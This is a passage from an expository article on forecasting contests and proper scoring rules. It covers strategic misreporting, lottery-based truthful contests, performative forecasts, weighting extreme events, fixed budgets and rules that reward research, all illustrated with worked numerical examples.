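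Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, show that the leader can also have a reason to lie, in the opposite direction. Suppose Cara enters a contest with ten yes/no questions and knows which answer to each has a 90% chance. Her only rival knows nothing and always reports 50%. If she reports 90%, she wins when at least eight of the likely answers turn out right and ties when seven do, for a 96% chance of winning. If she reports 70%, she wins with seven and ties with six, for a 99% chance. Her expected penalty is higher, but an unlucky run is less likely to make her lose. Monroe and colleagues compare her to a sports team that slows the game down to protect a lead. They prove that, in contests like this one, forecasters won't all settle on nearly honest reports, however many questions there are.

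They also find conditions under which two forecasters report almost honestly. Each must be quite unsure what the other will report and think the contest is close. The chance of winning then rises almost linearly with the score, so a forecaster who maximises one nearly maximises the other. This holds only if there are few enough questions for the best forecaster to have a real competitor, because over many questions even a small difference in skill decides the contest. With three or more good forecasters, each has to beat the best of the others, which again favours exaggeration.

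Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data science site Kaggle to predict American college basketball games, modelled the other entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) quotes the winner of a 2022 contest who tried to "deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". The paper also warns that rankings of language models can reward the same behaviour. For example, if many questions depend on one election, a model that treats the result as certain may come first by luck.

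Monroe and colleagues suggest showing contestants less of the leaderboard, so they don't know who is far ahead or behind. They also conjecture that one of the best forecasters still usually gets the highest score, even when the reports are far from honest. An organiser who only wants to find talent may therefore mind strategic reports less than one who wants to use the forecasts.

### Drawing the winner by lottery

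Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best for every belief unless it picks the winner partly at random. Suppose the only question is whether it will rain, and the rival's report is fixed. Without randomness, each possible report either wins or loses if it rains, and likewise if it stays dry. That leaves only four patterns of winning and losing for infinitely many beliefs, so some different beliefs must share a best report.

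Their repair is a lottery in which better scores earn better odds. With n forecasters and penalties between 0 and 1, a forecaster's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (average penalty of the others − own penalty).

These chances are never negative and always add up to 1. Forecasters cannot change the others' penalties, so they maximise their chance of winning by minimising their own expected penalty. If two forecasters both believe 60% and one reports 60% while the other reports 100%, the honest one expects to win 58% of the time. The idea comes from Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004), in which each forecaster is paid the difference between their own score and the average score of the others. If each forecaster's chance were instead proportional to their score, forecasters would shade their reports, because the total of the scores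 differs between rainy and dry days.

The best forecaster often loses the lottery. No one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so with 100 entrants even a perfect forecaster wins at most 2% of the time. The incentive to report honestly is also weak, since misreporting by ten percentage points lowers the chance of winning by only 0.01/n. If two forecasters compete and the true chance of each event is 70%, one who reports 70% beats one who reports 90% just 52% of the time, and averaging the odds over more events doesn't change this. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no truthful contest between two forecasters over one event can do better without sometimes favouring the less accurate one. They also show that no truthful contest of this kind can always favour the forecaster with the better logarithmic score, because logarithmic penalties have no upper limit.

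With many independent events, the organiser can hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. This method is truthful if learning about one event wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others, and it becomes almost certain to pick the best forecaster as the number of events grows. In the example, the better forecaster wins about 66% of the time after 100 events and 98% after 2,500. With the same two reports, an ordinary contest would pick the better forecaster about 99% of the time after 100 events, but it doesn't guarantee honest reports.

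### Money that is worth more in some outcomes

Even without a rival, a forecaster may value the payment differently in different outcomes. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is p, and a unit of the payment is worth a when it rains and b when it doesn't, the best report under any strictly proper rule is pa/(pa + (1 − p)b). For example, if the payment is in a currency that doubles in value when it rains, a forecaster who believes the chance is 0.7 should report about 0.82. Hedging by risk-averse forecasters also distorts reports, but this distortion occurs even if the forecaster is risk-neutral and has no other stake in the event.

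Drawing on joint work with Schervish and Kadane, Seidenfeld's (2021) *Some strategic aspects of forecasting with strictly proper scoring rules* gives an example with three states of the world. The forecaster thinks the states are equally likely and values a dollar equally in each, but the exchange rate between dollars and euros depends on the state. The organiser scores the probability of each state by squared error and collects the penalty in either dollars or euros.

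| State | Value of $1 | Best report, penalty in dollars | Best report, penalty in euros | Expected penalty in dollars | Expected penalty in euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0.67 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.222 | 0.250 |
| 2 | €1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 3 | €2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.222 | 0.139 |
| Total | | | | 0.667 | 0.611 |

Each expected penalty in the table is calculated from the probabilities reported in that currency. Before the state is known, this forecaster values a dollar and a euro equally, so they prefer to pay the penalties in euros, where the expected penalty is lower. If they can choose the currency separately for each state, they will use dollars for state 1 and euros for state 3, and report 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6. These add up to only 5/6, although each is the best report in its own currency.

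Schervish and colleagues point out that bets don't create this preference. At the forecaster's fair prices, every bet has an expected value of zero in either currency. Under a proper score, even an honest report has an expected penalty, and the size of that penalty depends on the probabilities.

The forecaster's choices don't reveal which probabilities they really believe. Someone would make the same choices if they thought the states were equally likely and valued a dollar the same in every state, or if they believed the probabilities were 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 and valued a euro the same in every state. Seidenfeld asks whether philosophers who score beliefs by accuracy face the same problem, since a unit of accuracy could also be worth different amounts in different states.

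### Asking people about their own decisions

A person can affect the event if the question is about their own choice. Suppose a student believes the four answers to a multiple-choice question have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 30% and 0%. A correct answer earns $1, and the student also earns $2 × (1 − squared error) for stating the probability that the chosen answer is right. Choosing the most likely answer and reporting honestly earns $1.92 on average. Choosing the impossible answer and reporting 0% earns $2 for certain.

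Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, work out when a researcher can reward an honest report without changing the decision. This is always possible when the question asks for the expected payoff of the chosen action, or for that payoff plus an amount that depends on the state of the world but not on the action. The researcher can then make the reward for an honest report rise with the true expected payoff, so the best action for the decision is also the best for the report. For the student, the probability of being right is the expected payoff in dollars, and the matching-probabilities method works. A student who has a chance p of being right and reports it honestly wins the prize with probability (1 + p²)/2, which is highest for the most likely answer.

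Asking students for the probability that they will reach a certain score on a whole test can distort their answers to the test. Suppose two questions depend on the same unknown fact, so that the right answers are either A and A, with probability 51%, or B and B. Answering A to both has the highest expected score, 1.02, but a 49% chance of getting nothing right. Answering A and B is certain to get exactly one right. A student who earns a small bonus for predicting whether the score will be at least 1 may prefer A and B because the prediction is then certain to be correct. Pęski and Stewart prove that when each correct answer earns money, no payment scheme avoids such distortions for every belief a student might hold. The researcher can instead ask for the expected score, or the expected improvement from one half of the test to the other.

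They find the same flaw in the original experiment on gender and competition, which paid participants for correctly guessing their rank. Someone unlikely to come first could do badly on purpose and be paid for guessing last place. A researcher can avoid the problem entirely by asking for the person's whole belief about the state of the world and then paying for either the decision or the belief, chosen at random. This takes longer when there are many states.

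### Forecasts that change what happens

McCarthy's 1956 paper on scoring rules explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying could influence the event. A forecast that influences the event is *performative*. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) call such a forecast correct if it matches the probability the event has once the forecast is announced.

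For example, suppose a bank's customers withdraw money when they hear it may fail. If the forecast chance of failure is r, the actual chance is 0.1 + 0.8r.

| Forecast chance of failure | Actual chance after the forecast | Expected squared error | Squared gap between forecast and actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.2125 | 0.0025 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.2125 | 0.0025 |
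| 100% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The forecast of 50% is self-fulfilling and the only correct one, but it has the highest expected squared error. The forecaster scores best by announcing that the bank will certainly survive or certainly fail, because either announcement makes the outcome easier to predict.

When a forecast can affect the outcome, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose officials order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a wave of Covid-19 is above 50%, and a wave comes if and only if they don't. Any forecast above 50% prevents the wave, and any other forecast lets it happen. The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving a *conditional forecast*, with one probability for each thing the officials might do, here 100% without distancing and 0% with it. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which things can influence which, a correct conditional forecast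 is guaranteed to exist if and only if the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition and no hidden factor affects both the condition and the outcome.

Ordinary scores can reward false forecasts when the forecast affects which action is taken. Suppose a firm can run campaign A, which has a 50% chance of success, or campaign B, which has 25%, and runs the one with the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the firm runs A and the expected squared error is 0.25. The forecaster can lower this to 0.19 by reporting 20% for A and 25% for B, so that the firm runs B. The firm never finds out that the forecast for A was false, because it never runs A. Boeken and colleagues prove that essentially no ordinary score is proper for every way a forecast might influence the choice of action. Some ways of choosing respond to honest forecasts with an action whose result is hard to predict,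 and to false ones with an action whose result is easy to predict.

If the firm always takes the action that looks best according to the forecast, it can give the forecaster a share of its payoff. The forecaster then wants the firm to run campaign A, but does equally well by reporting 90% or 50% for it. Adding a small strictly proper score for the chosen campaign makes reporting 50% strictly best. The weight on this score must be smaller than the gap between the campaigns' expected payoffs, which is 0.25 if success is worth 1. With a weight of 0.2, the forecaster earns 0.65 by being honest and 0.41 by steering the firm to B. With a weight of 5, the forecaster earns 4.25 by being honest and 4.31 by steering. Even with the smaller weight, the forecaster has no strict incentive to be honest about B, since the firm does not run it.

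To get honest forecasts for both campaigns, the firm can choose one at random, giving each a nonzero probability, and divide the forecaster's penalty by the probability of choosing the campaign it ran. The forecaster's expected penalty is then the sum of the expected penalties for the two campaigns, whatever the probabilities, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the choice. The firm must know the probabilities and must sometimes run the worse campaign.

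Another remedy is to score only the divergence, which for the bank is the last column of the table. The organiser can estimate it from several outcomes. If n similar banks receive the same forecast r, fail independently, and a share s of them fail, the penalty is

(s − r)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

On average, the subtracted term removes the part of the first term that comes from luck. The expected penalty then equals the squared gap, so the forecaster does best to report 50%. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works for conditional forecasts too, provided a correct forecast exists, although it can check forecasts only for actions that people take. The organiser needs at least two outcomes for each such action, so the method can't score a forecast about a single bank.

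## How should one choose among strictly proper rules?

Under every strictly proper rule, reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected penalty. But the rules can rank inaccurate forecasts differently, and almost every real forecast is somewhat inaccurate. They also differ in how much a forecaster gains by becoming more accurate, which matters when accuracy takes work.

### Two rules, two winners

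Dana gives dry weather, rain and snow probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Eli gives them 0.52, 0.48 and 0. The day is dry.

| Rule | Dana's penalty | Eli's penalty | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.693 | 0.654 | Eli |
| Quadratic | 0.375 | 0.461 | Dana |
| Spherical | 0.184 | 0.265 | Dana |

The logarithmic rule uses only the probability of dry weather, which Eli put slightly higher. The other two rules also penalise Eli for placing all the remaining probability on rain.

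More data may not settle such disagreements. Suppose a dam has a 1% chance of failing each year. Dana always says 3% and Eli always says 0.1%. Under squared error, Dana's error adds 0.0004 to the expected penalty and Eli's adds 0.00008, so Eli wins in the long run. Under the logarithmic rule, Dana's error adds 0.009 and Eli's adds 0.014, so Dana wins. Eli misleads someone who would evacuate at a 0.5% chance, and Dana misleads someone who would evacuate only at 2%. Squared error gives these two people equal weight, while the logarithmic rule gives far more to the one with the lower threshold. Waghmare and Ziegel conclude that no proper rule avoids this problem, so an organiser has to pick one to suit the application.

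An organiser who only wants to understand the forecasts can compute several scores, as Pic and colleagues recommend, but one who pays forecasters must choose a formula in advance.

### Credit for near misses

Suppose a storm can cause no, minor or severe damage, and it causes severe damage. Dana had given these outcomes probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and Eli had given them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Both have a logarithmic penalty of 1.20 and a quadratic penalty of 0.86. Neither rule reflects that minor damage is closer to severe damage than no damage is. The ranked probability score, which adds up squared errors over the thresholds between categories, gives Dana a penalty of 0.50 and Eli 0.85.

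When outcomes have no order, such as which of five candidates will win an election, there are no near misses to reward. When they are ordered, whether to reward near misses depends on what the forecast is for. A town that prepared for minor damage copes better with a severe storm than one that prepared for none, which is a reason to use the ranked score or the CRPS. Bernardo's argument that only the probability near the true value should count suits a scientist comparing theories, since being close may not help a theory that ruled out the observed value.

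### Averages over easy and hard questions

Organisers usually rank forecasters by their average score over many questions. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, show that the most uncertain questions can dominate this average. In their example, two normally distributed quantities have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. If a forecaster gets the spread wrong by the same percentage on both, the more variable quantity adds ten times as much to the CRPS. Under squared error, if the mean is wrong by the same fraction of the standard deviation on both, the more variable quantity adds a hundred times as much.

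Suppose Dana forecasts twice the true spread for the calm quantity and gets the variable one right. Eli gets the calm one right and forecasts a spread 30% too wide for the variable one.

| Added expected penalty | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| Logarithmic rule | 0.318 | 0.058 |
| Scaled CRPS | 0.137 | 0.023 |

Dana wins under the CRPS although her relative error is much larger. The same effect can distort tests of weather models that predict each station's reading from the other stations. Predictions for isolated stations are the most uncertain, so they affect the score most, and doing well where there is plenty of data improves a model's score only a little.

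Bolin and Wallin's remedy, the *scaled CRPS*, is as easy to compute from an ensemble as the CRPS itself. With X and X′ again drawn independently from the report, the penalty is

E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|.

The first term measures the error relative to the reported spread, and the second keeps the forecaster from claiming an enormous spread. To see why the score is strictly proper, let H(r) be the expected CRPS of someone who believes r and reports it. Apart from constants, the scaled score is CRPS/H(r) + ln H(r). For a forecaster who believes p and reports r, the expected CRPS is at least H(p), so the expected scaled score is at least H(p)/H(r) + ln H(r). With x = H(p)/H(r), this equals x − ln x + ln H(p), which is smallest at x = 1. Only an honest report reaches that minimum.

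Many organisers use a simpler correction, the *skill score*, which divides a forecaster's average penalty by that of a reference forecast. Bolin and Wallin note that the result is generally improper even if the original score is proper. Suppose the only question is whether it will rain, and the reference forecast is 10%. Its squared error is 0.81 if it rains and 0.01 if it doesn't. Dividing by these numbers makes an error on a dry day count 81 times as much as the same error on a rainy day, so someone who believes 30% does best to report about 0.5%.

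Sometimes questions about larger quantities should count for more. Bolin and Wallin give the example of forecasting disease cases by county. A score that removed the effect of scale would give a person in a small county more weight than a person in a large one.

### Judging forecasters only after disasters

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) argues that people often judge forecasts only after something extreme has happened. Its examples are the praise for economists who predicted the 2008 financial crisis and the trial that followed the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. The court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public, but the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

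They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and an unpredictable part with variance 2/3. A well-informed forecaster reports the predictable part. An uninformed one always reports 0, the overall average. An alarmist adds 2.5 to the well-informed forecast. The last column of the table gives the expected value of a weighted score, explained below, when the forecasters report the matching normal distributions.

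| Forecaster | Squared error, all outcomes | Squared error, highest 5% of outcomes | CRPS, thresholds above 1.64 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.019 |
| Uninformed | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.020 |
| Alarmist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 0.57 |

The alarmist is by far the worst overall but the best on the highest 5% of outcomes. An outcome of 2 usually requires luck as well as a high predictable part, and the predictable part averages only 0.67 in such cases. The well-informed forecaster is then 1.33 too low on average, because nobody could have forecast the luck, while the alarmist is only 1.17 too high. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the forecast instead. Outcomes average 1 when the well-informed forecaster says 1, but also when the alarmist says 3.5.

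Forecasters who know that only extreme cases will count have a reason to exaggerate. If the penalty for forecasting a flood with probability r is (1 − r)² when a flood comes and nothing otherwise, everyone does best to forecast a certain flood. When the forecast is a distribution for a quantity and the score counts only if the outcome is above some value, a forecaster does best to report their distribution conditional on the outcome being above that value. Someone who gives such outcomes a 5% chance therefore does best to say they are certain. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday, after which the managers ask whether anyone predicted it. If they check only such days, even a well-calibrated forecast will seem too low.

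### Weighting thresholds instead of cases

An organiser who cares most about extremes can keep every case and give more weight to the important thresholds, as Matheson and Winkler's version of the CRPS allows. In 2011 Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan suggested such weighted scores for comparing forecasts of extreme events. The score multiplies the squared error at each threshold u by a weight w(u) fixed in advance:

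∫ w(u) (R(u) − 1{y ≤ u})² du.

This is proper because the weight depends on the threshold and not on the outcome, so at each threshold the forecaster still faces an ordinary squared error on every occasion. The last column shows the simulation scores with a weight of 1 above 1.64 and 0 below it. The alarmist is now penalized for false alarms on ordinary days and comes last by a wide margin. With zero weight below 1.64, the score does not depend on the shape of the distribution there, but a small positive weight there makes it strictly proper.

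The weighted score concentrates on extremes, but it separates the well-informed forecaster from the uninformed one by only 8%, compared with 18% under the ordinary CRPS. Lerch and colleagues cite the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, which suggests that tests using the unweighted logarithmic score are better at detecting which of two forecasts is superior. Bolin (2025) describes a weighted version of the scaled CRPS for organisers who face both extremes and varying uncertainty.

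Proper scores also cannot check the far tail of a distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel report a theorem by Brehmer and Kirstin Strokorb that, under weak conditions, any distribution has another with almost the same expected score but a different tail. For example, mixing a Cauchy distribution into a normal one with a weight of one billionth hardly changes the expected score, but it makes an outcome 20 standard deviations from the normal's mean vastly more likely.

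### Paying from a fixed budget

An organiser with $10 per question can pay $10 × (1 − squared error) and never overspend or ask the forecaster for money. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so no fixed budget can cover it. Capping the penalty makes the rule improper, as in the influenza contest. A better solution is to accept only reports between 1% and 99%. Forecasters with beliefs in that range still do best to be honest, and the others do best to report the nearest limit. The largest penalty is then 4.61, so the organiser can pay $10 × (1 − penalty/4.61). But even a forecaster who knows nothing and says 50% gets $8.49, so little of the $10 is left to reward knowledge.

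Squared error also gives weak incentives near the truth. A misreport of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the expected penalty, or 10 cents out of $10. Bolin and Wallin note that this is true of smooth proper rules in general. The truthful report minimises the expected penalty, so its slope there is zero and the added penalty for a small misreport grows with the square of the error.

The organiser can make the loss steeper for some probabilities by making it flatter for others. Every yes/no rule is a weighted mixture of decisions at different thresholds, and squared error spreads its weight evenly from 0 to 1. If the organiser puts all the weight between 0.4 and 0.6, with the same $10 limit, a misreport of 0.1 inside that range costs 50 cents. But a forecaster who believes 0.7 then has no reason to say 0.7 rather than 0.9.

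### Paying for research

Forecasters may have to do research before they have anything useful to report. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) looks for the proper rule that gives the largest expected gain from this research when payments have fixed upper and lower limits. In its model, the organiser and the forecaster start with the same probability, the *prior*, and the forecaster chooses whether to do the research that would refine it.

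Among rules with the same payment limits, the one that rewards research most puts all its weight on the prior. If the prior is 50%, a report above 50% earns $10 if the event happens, a report below 50% earns $10 if it doesn't, and everything else earns nothing. Economists call this rule *V-shaped* because the graph of its expected payment is a V. When the rule is written as penalties, its entropy is tent-shaped and peaks at the prior. The gain from research is the entropy at the prior minus the average entropy at the beliefs the research might lead to. Replacing any dome-shaped entropy with straight lines from its peak at the prior down to its two ends lowers the entropy everywhere else, which raises the gain without breaking the payment limits.

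The table gives the expected gain from a study that will move a belief of 50% up or down with equal chances.

| Rule, paying at most $10 | Belief moves to 25% or 75% | Belief moves to 45% or 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, reports from 1% to 99% | $0.28 | $0.01 |
| Quadratic | $0.63 | $0.03 |
| V-shaped | $2.50 | $0.50 |

The organiser needs to know only the prior, not what the study might find. For example, suppose students review proofs in which 80% of the steps are correct. A student who reports more than 80% for a step gets $2.50 if it is correct, and one who reports less gets $10 if it is wrong. A student who hasn't checked the step expects $2 either way, and checking raises that to $4. If the organiser doesn't know the prior, Li and colleagues prove that the quadratic rule's worst-case guarantee is within a constant factor of the best possible.

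The gap between rules grows when one piece of work covers many questions. Suppose a review covers ten steps, each equally likely to be right or wrong, and careful reading has a 10% chance of settling each step. If the organiser averages ten V-shaped scores, the student's expected gain from careful reading is 50 cents. If the student picks one step after reading and the organiser scores only that one, the expected gain is $3.26, because the student has a 65% chance of settling at least one step. Li and colleagues show that a rule of this kind always achieves at least an eighth of the best possible gain.

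These rules are not strictly proper. Liu and Saona point out that someone whose belief is 0.75 gets the same payments for reporting 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9, so the organiser learns only which side of the prior the belief is on. Li and colleagues answer that mixing in a tiny amount of a strictly proper rule restores strictness at almost no loss. But if the quadratic rule makes up 1% of the mixture, a misreport of 0.1 costs the forecaster only a tenth of a cent, so the incentive to be honest is strict but very small.

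The V shape also assumes that the forecaster does one piece of research. After a study has moved the belief from 50% to 75%, a second study that would move it to 70% or 80% would not raise the forecaster's expected payment, because both beliefs lead to the same payments. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, study forecasters who can keep refining their predictions, and find that familiar smooth rules can then be optimal. The quadratic rule is optimal in one setting with many possible ways of learning, and the logarithmic rule is optimal when the forecaster learns about a coin of unknown bias from repeated tosses.

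Liu and Saona extend the one-study model to forecasters with exponential utility. The best rule still has one pair of payments for reports above the prior and another for reports below it, and these payments depend only on the prior and the degree of risk aversion. Some risk aversion can increase the amount a forecaster will pay for the study. With a prior of 50% and a study that moves the forecaster's belief to 25% or 75%, a risk-neutral forecaster will pay up to $2.50 and a moderately risk-averse one up to $2.63, because the study also makes the payment less risky. For extremely risk-averse forecasters the amount falls towards zero, because the study still leaves a chance of getting nothing.

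### A prize for coming close

*Incentivizing Information Acquisition* (Wu, 2024) studies the same question for quantities. The forecaster chooses how precisely to measure, at a cost, and then reports a single number. The organiser has a fixed budget and no other use for the money. For normal errors and most other common kinds, the best scheme pays the whole budget if the report is within some distance of the outcome and nothing otherwise. Because there are only two possible payments, this scheme is best whatever the forecaster's attitude to risk.

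When errors are normally distributed, more precision makes errors smaller than one standard deviation more likely and larger ones less likely. Paying the full prize for the smaller errors therefore strengthens the incentive to be precise, while paying for the larger ones weakens it. So the best cutoff for the prize is one standard deviation of the forecaster's own error, which means the forecaster wins 68% of the time. If nobody would do the work on those terms, the organiser raises the cutoff just enough to make it worthwhile.

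This score elicits the modal interval, the interval of a given width most likely to contain the outcome. It doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. Wu notes that asking for the precision as well wouldn't help, because the forecaster would state whichever precision brought the highest expected payment.

### Starting from the user's decision

If an organiser knows what the forecast is for, the penalty can be the loss that results from acting on it. Suppose salting the roads costs a town $20,000, and ice on unsalted roads costs it $100,000. The town should salt when the chance of ice is above 20%. On a night when the true chance is 25%, Dana says 15% and Eli says 60%. Dana's forecast is much closer, so her expected squared error is lower. But if the town follows her forecast, it doesn't salt, and its expected loss is $5,000 higher than if it follows Eli's and salts.

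In a town where ice would cost only $50,000, the threshold is 40%, and this time Eli's forecast does the harm, leading the town to salt when it shouldn't and raising its expected loss by $7,500. An organiser who serves both towns can add their losses, and one who serves hundreds can weight each threshold by the money at stake there. Waghmare and Ziegel cite Buja and colleagues, who argued in 2005 that scores for yes/no events should reflect the relative costs of the two kinds of error, and Johnstone and colleagues, who in 2011 proposed rules adapted to the user's utility function.

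The same method works for quantities. If the strawberry shop loses $3 for every crate it runs short and $1 for every crate left over, its loss is four times the pinball penalty at the 75% level. Paying the forecaster according to that loss elicits the 75% quantile of demand, which is how much the shop should order. But it gives the forecaster no reason to think about any other part of the distribution. If the price of strawberries changes and the shop needs the 60% quantile instead, the old forecasts won't contain it.
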